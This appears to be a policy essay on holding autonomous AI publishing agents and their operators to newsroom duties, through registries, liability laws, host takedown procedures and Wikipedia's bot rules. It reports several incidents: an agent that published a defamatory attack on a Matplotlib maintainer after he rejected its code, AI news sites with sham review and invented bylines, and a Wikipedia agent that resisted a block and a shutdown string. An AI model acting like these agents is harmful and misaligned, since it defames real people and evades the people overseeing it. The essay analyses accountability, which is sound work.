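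The operator could also test ways of delivering corrections by randomly dividing readers of a false story into two groups, using temporary codes instead of names. One group would get the usual notice on the article, and the other would also see a banner on their next visit to any page of the site. About 700 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if the correction reached 10 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of the other. Two weeks later, the operator could ask both groups, and people who never saw the false story, when the pool will close.

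If nearly everyone saw the correction within a day and remembered it, publishing first would be a reasonable policy for routine stories. If only one person in six saw it, the policy would be hard to defend for any story that could hurt someone, since most readers would go on believing a false accusation. The operator could run this test on its own website within a few months, but only the AI companies have the records needed to fill in the row for AI answers.

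## Whether newsroom duties can bind an agent that has no newsroom

Newsroom duties work on publishers that have a name, staff and a reputation to lose. Ars Technica had all three, and within days it retracted an article that contained invented quotations. The article was about an AI agent that had published an attack on a stranger, and nobody knew who ran the agent.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

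Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of Matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four blog posts on the case (saved by Longterm Wiki), explains that AI tools had flooded the project with poor code. The maintainers therefore required every submission to involve a human who understood the code.

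In February 2026 an AI agent using the account name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make Matplotlib faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, new software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to act on the internet. Shambaugh rejected the change as a matter of routine. The agent replied with a link to a blog post about him and the words "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

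The post was about 1,100 words long, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates it to 11 February. The agent had searched Shambaugh's past code for signs of hypocrisy and the internet for personal information. It wrote that he had acted out of ego, insecurity and fear of competition, and accused him of prejudice.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives a more mundane explanation for the rejection. The agent had broken the rule about human involvement and taken a task that he had set aside for beginners. Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone. He also says the attack presented invented details as fact.

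The agent soon published an apology, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to its post rather than to his reply or the original discussion.

### The operator comes forward

The operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously in mid-February, after leaving the agent running for six days. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's fourth post, quotes the operator calling the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software.

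The operator took two precautions that protected nobody else. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, to keep the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, and to blog often about its work because reading a blog was easier than getting messages. The operator was therefore supervising the agent by reading what it had already published. When the agent mentioned a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they did not order the attack or read it before it was published, and that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they told it only to "act more professional".

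A text file defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", with instructions to champion free speech and not to stand down when it was right. It banned leaking private information and being an "asshole", and left everything else "fair game". The file also invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

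This account may be untrue, since the operator is anonymous and supplied no activity logs. Shambaugh gives a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The agent's public record supports his main guess, because it shows 59 hours of activity at regular intervals, day and night, with the attack published eight hours in.

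Shambaugh's only quick remedy was to publish his own version of events, which took him hours that day. He later asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosted the agent's account and blog, to preserve the account as a public record. The account then became inactive. He could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub to hand over the account's details, but that is slow and expensive, and the details might have led only to a disposable email address.

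He was also unusually well prepared. He understood OpenClaw, knew that an AI had written the attack, and had already removed his personal information from data brokers' lists. Someone who had never heard of AI agents might have thought an obsessive stranger was after them.

### Which newsroom duties would have helped

A right of reply would probably have done little. Shambaugh could have told the agent that the task was for beginners, but the agent had already ignored that explanation in the GitHub discussion. A request for comment might have made matters worse, since "I am about to publish this, do you wish to respond?" sounds like a threat when it comes from someone who wants you to accept their code.

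A second reader had a better chance of stopping the post. The operator disliked the agent's tone enough to complain about it afterwards, and might have blocked the attack if asked first. But the operator had kept telling the agent not to ask. A fixed rule would be more reliable, such as holding any post that names a living person until the operator approves it. Most posts about bug fixes would still go out without review. The rule would have to be in software the agent couldn't change, because the agent could edit a rule in its personality file.

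The agent's apology served partly as a correction, but a newspaper would also have put a notice on the attack itself or replaced it with a retraction. That matters because most of the people who sided with the agent had followed a direct link to the attack.

A named publisher would probably have made the most difference, because Shambaugh could have written to the operator on the first day and asked for the post to come down. An operator who expected such letters might also have read the blog more often, or written a milder personality file. Shambaugh already knew that AI wrote the post and needed to know whose AI it was, so a label saying that AI wrote it would have added nothing.

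### The Wire by Acutus

An operator can also make its site look like a newsroom while doing very little checking. The Wire by Acutus, an American news site launched in December 2025, advertised "independent reporting" but named no editors or reporters. Johnston (2026) ran the site's 94 articles through the AI detector Pangram for *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, an investigation published in Model Republic. Pangram classed 69 per cent of the articles as fully AI-generated, 28 per cent as partly AI-generated, and the remaining three articles as human-written.

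Acutus had accidentally exposed its editorial records to anyone who looked at the site's code. An AI reviewer scored each draft for things like quotation accuracy and AP style, and listed problems for someone to resolve. The median time between resolving the first problem and the last was 44 seconds, and publication followed a median of 10 seconds later. Somebody may have read the draft before starting on the list, so the whole review may have taken longer. But the site published 42 of the 94 articles while the AI reviewer's overall verdict was still "needs_revision". Since a person apparently pressed the button, Acutus wasn't strictly an autonomous publishing agent, but its checkpoint didn't stop anything.

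Acutus also sought interviews. In April 2026 a reporter called "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, and offered only written questions. Johnston found no such reporter, and the site's code referred to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". Chen had approached the campaign group PauseAI in February, according to its *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. A Harvard professor did answer questions from Acutus, and wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to help a group of independent journalists.

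One article criticised John Sherman, a campaigner for AI safety, for remarks on his podcast. Acutus reported that it had contacted clients of his unrelated video business to ask if they knew about the remarks and would keep working with him. A reporter might have a good reason to ask this, but when an agent can send the questions to every client with almost no effort, asking for comment can itself damage someone's livelihood.

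Johnston traced Acutus to Novus Public Affairs, a public relations firm. One of the site's articles used the firm's president as a source without disclosing the connection. Johnston also suspects that a political fund backed by OpenAI's president paid for the site, though Futurism calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the fund distanced themselves from the site, which had published nothing new since the story broke. Exposure seems to have stopped Acutus, probably because the people linked to it had clients and reputations to protect.

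### Correspondents who don't exist

We News, a site that covers Canada from Hong Kong, credits its AI-written stories to invented journalists. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘AI correspondents’* (2026) counts 121 of them, including "Leah Qammaniq", whose biography describes her as an Inuk journalist raised in Nunavut. Her stories came from real northern newsrooms. A detection company analysed just over 200 articles by another persona, "Geneviève Tremblay", and found rewrites of stories from outlets such as the CBC and the Montreal Gazette.

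We News labels these profiles as AI-generated, but each has a realistic photograph, and a reader has to look at the small print to learn that the person is imaginary. The Canadian Press' *Byline or bot?* (2026) reports that even the editor-in-chief, "Gordon Halloway", is a persona. When the agency tried to question the staff by chat, it got error messages, and its email to the site's contact address bounced.

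The case of "Daniel Robson" was more deceptive. Canadian outlets removed his work in September 2026 after learning that he was probably not a real person. An editor at Türkiye Today had asked Les Perreaux, the editor of the Canadian magazine Policy Options, to vouch for Robson, and mentioned that Robson had refused a video call. Perreaux realised he couldn't vouch for Robson either. Türkiye Today concluded that the persona seemed intended to attack Moroccan dissidents. Perreaux thinks the AI mattered less than the human using it to deceive editors.

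False bylines existed long before AI, but an operator can now create a hundred of them in an afternoon, each with a picture and a biography. The articles can also hurt real people. Vescera (2026), in *Inside a Surrey ‘local news’ site run by AI*, found that a site in British Columbia had published false information about a Vancouver politician and an AI-generated picture of a real murder victim.

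### The case against the newsroom model

Sceptics argue that these cases show newsroom duties were always meant for people. A reporter checks a quotation partly because she would be ashamed to get it wrong. An agent can generate an apology, but it has no career to protect, and its operator can replace it with an identical copy under a new name. Shambaugh makes this point on The Shamblog in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the third of his posts, by comparison with Ars Technica, whose readers knew whom to blame and how to put pressure on it.

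The operator could feel shame, but can hide. Rathbun's operator hid with little effort, and We News has an owner in Hong Kong, a host in France and a contact address that doesn't work. The president of News Media Canada, which represents publishers, says suing such a site is slow and expensive wherever it is based. People can also run openly available models on their own computers, where no AI company can see what they are doing.

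Volume is another obstacle. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) examined a network of Facebook pages that recycled the same fabricated stories and published 3,919 posts on one day in May 2026. Checking each post for ten minutes would have taken 653 hours, a full day's work for about 82 editors. By August, NewsGuard was tracking more than 3,700 AI-generated sites, up from 277 in June 2023. A press regulator that spent one working day on each site would need about 14 years.

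The sceptics' most interesting objection is that newsroom language gives agents credibility they haven't earned. Acutus told AI systems reading its site that it followed AP style and a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard". Readers associate words like "correspondent" and "fact-checked" with people who risk something by being wrong. If a regulator drew up newsroom standards for agents, a site like Acutus could write a policy and advertise its compliance without hiring an editor, which would cost much more.

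*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, divides editorial authority into the right to decide what gets published, a recognised claim to knowledge, and responsibility for the outcome. Rathbun's operator let the agent decide what to publish and distanced themselves from responsibility for the outcome. We News imitates the claim to knowledge by inventing a reporter who grew up in Nunavut.

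These are strong objections to relying on an agent's promises, but they are weaker against duties that fall on people and companies, because an operator can be liable even if the agent feels nothing. An operator can also switch an agent off, so Rathbun was wrong to argue in a comment that an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions.

### Tracing an agent to its operator

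Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). "I did not instruct it to attack" would therefore be a poor defence for Rathbun's operator in a Californian court. But the law doesn't help anyone find the operator. Srinivasan wants policymakers to require technical records that make harm traceable, especially where several companies' agents work together.

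Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registry that works like licence plates. The operator, a person or company, registers an agent with an independent body and receives an identifier for it. A website can check that the identifier exists without learning who is behind it. If the agent does harm, the injured party can ask for the operator's identity, which the body holding it discloses only after due legal process. The registry could also store details such as the agent's model and what its operator has authorised it to do.

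In the Shambaugh case, GitHub could have asked for the identifier before letting the account publish. Shambaugh could then have sent his complaint to the registry, which could have forwarded it to the operator the same day and kept the operator's name secret unless a court ordered otherwise. This extends the proposal, which deals mainly with tracing, but a message that reaches the operator would help most victims more than a name and the prospect of a lawsuit.

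An agent can split into several copies or merge with another, so the scheme's registry has to track its descendants. A central list of who runs which agents would attract hackers and governments. Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start without new legislation. They also leave each website free to ignore the identifiers, so an operator who wanted to stay hidden could use a site that didn't require them.

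Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require some agents to register. Goodman (2026), a law professor, writes that supporters of the 29 June discussion draft hope independent agents can help people resist the power of big platforms. An agent acting for a consumer on a large platform would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency (DLA Piper, 2026). The government's standards institute would find or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

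The bill would create much of what is needed to trace a publishing agent, but for a different purpose. It defines these agents as ones a user has authorised to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner", so an agent whose operator hides may fall outside the definition. The bill is also aimed at large platforms, so it would do little about an agent that publishes on its own website.

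Canada is at an earlier stage. After the We News story, the AI minister's office told The Canadian Press that Canadians shouldn't be deceived by content that impersonates journalists, and pointed to a recently finished consultation on transparency.

### What hosts and platforms can do

An operator can hide from the public more easily than from the companies that store and distribute its work. English law uses this to deal with anonymous posts, by giving a website sued over a user's defamatory post a defence if it follows a set procedure. After a valid complaint from a victim who can't identify the author, the site has 48 hours to contact the author. The author then has five days to supply a name and address or agree to removal. If the author does neither, the site must take the post down within another 48 hours to keep the defence.

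This procedure would suit agents fairly well, because somebody has to come forward or the post disappears, whether a person or a program wrote it. It would take up to about nine days, longer than Rathbun's operator stayed silent, and a shorter deadline might make sense for accounts that publish automatically. The procedure could also remove accurate posts, if their authors would rather lose them than give a name.

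American law gives hosts much less reason to act, because it generally protects them from liability for what their users publish. Requiring hosts to pass on complaints would be a modest change, since they wouldn't have to judge whether a post was true.

Chris Arsenault, who teaches journalism at Western University in Ontario, doubts that regulation can do much, because a cheap model can produce the text and "you can always find somebody to host it". But a site also needs readers and money. We News appears to have vanished from Google's search results, though it remains online. The Facebook network earned money through Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges, which placed advertisements from public bodies and companies that didn't know where their money was going. If advertising systems paid only identified operators, much of the motive for running such networks would disappear,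 though propagandists like the person behind Daniel Robson would still have theirs.

Companies could also restrict publishing tools to identified operators. For example, a blogging service could let anyone type a post anonymously but require proof of identity before connecting software that posts automatically. Agents can also use an ordinary web browser, so the service would have to look for accounts that behave like software, and it would sometimes mistake a fast typist for an agent and ask for identification. That mistake could be dangerous for a dissident who blogs anonymously. A daily publishing limit on each unidentified account would be safer and would still make it hard to run 121 correspondents.

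### How Wikipedia treats AI agents

For years, Wikipedia has overseen automated contributors in ways that don't depend on whether they feel shame. Bots may edit if their operators disclose them and community editors approve them. Every change is public, editors can reverse it, and administrators can block the account.

In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began writing articles without that approval. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that volunteers who review new articles flagged its text as AI-generated on 6 March. The agent admitted it was an AI and wrote on its user page that it took "responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add". One editor silenced it with a string of characters designed to make its underlying model, Claude, stop responding, and another blocked the account.

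Blocked Wikipedia accounts can usually still edit their own discussion page. When an editor asked the agent there about its purpose, it replied at length and volunteered the full name of its supposed operator. Editors couldn't tell whether the name was right, and Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's identity. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) later identified the operator as a company's chief technology officer. An agent's own statement about who operates it can't replace a registry, because the agent might just as easily name someone else.

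The string of characters failed the second time, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent filed a complaint about the editors' conduct and lost access to its discussion page too. It kept complaining on a blog, though Gizmodo quotes it as calling the original block "fair". The block stayed in place even though both the agent and its operator had resisted it.

That same month, English Wikipedia tightened its rules. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains that the old guideline banned AI use only for writing new articles from scratch. Under the new one, editors may use AI to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the AI adds no content of its own. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, pointed out that an agent can run "24 hours per day".

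Wikipedia's rules apply to the account, so editors don't have to prove who or what is behind it. One editor said that they would treat an agent and a human pretending to be an agent the same way. But the system relies on volunteers noticing the edits. A second suspected agent, reported on 19 March, disguised its location and ignored warnings before editors blocked it. An agent that edits slowly, in a plausible style, could last much longer.

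Large AI companies can break the rules too. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation that runs Wikipedia found that OpenAI's agents had made unapproved edits, which readers never saw, and had tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. In this case, the foundation could at least name the company responsible.

### Testing whether the duties can be enforced

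In most cases so far, somebody noticed the agent and journalists took an interest. A better test would measure what happens to an ordinary complaint. Researchers could recruit 200 volunteers and have test agents publish a harmless falsehood about half of them, such as a claim that they collect stamps, and something true about the rest. Some of the agents' operators would register honestly, some with false details, and others would avoid registering. The volunteers would then complain to the host without a lawyer or any publicity.

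The researchers would record how many complaints reached a person who could stop the agent, how long that took, and whether the falsehood was corrected. They would also count the true posts that hosts removed. Finally, they would block the worst operators and time how long each took to return under a new name, since a ban does little to an operator who is back in ten minutes.

Even good results for registered agents could mislead, because careful operators are the likeliest to register:

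> share of harm remedied = share of harm caused by registered agents × share of complaints that reach the operator × share of those that lead to a remedy

Suppose 90 per cent of agents are registered but cause only 20 per cent of the harm. If 90 per cent of complaints about them reach the operator and 80 per cent of those lead to a correction or removal, the system remedies about 14 per cent of the harm (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8). Now suppose search engines and advertising systems stop serving unregistered agents, and those agents lose most of their readers. If registered agents then account for 60 per cent of the remaining harm, the system remedies about 43 per cent of it, and there is less harm in total.

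A registry should therefore publish more than the number of agents registered. It could sample complaints about AI-written posts across the web, including on sites that ignore the registry, and report what share could be traced to a responsible person. If that share stayed low after search engines and advertisers had joined in, the sceptics would be right that newsroom duties mainly bind operators who would have behaved well anyway.
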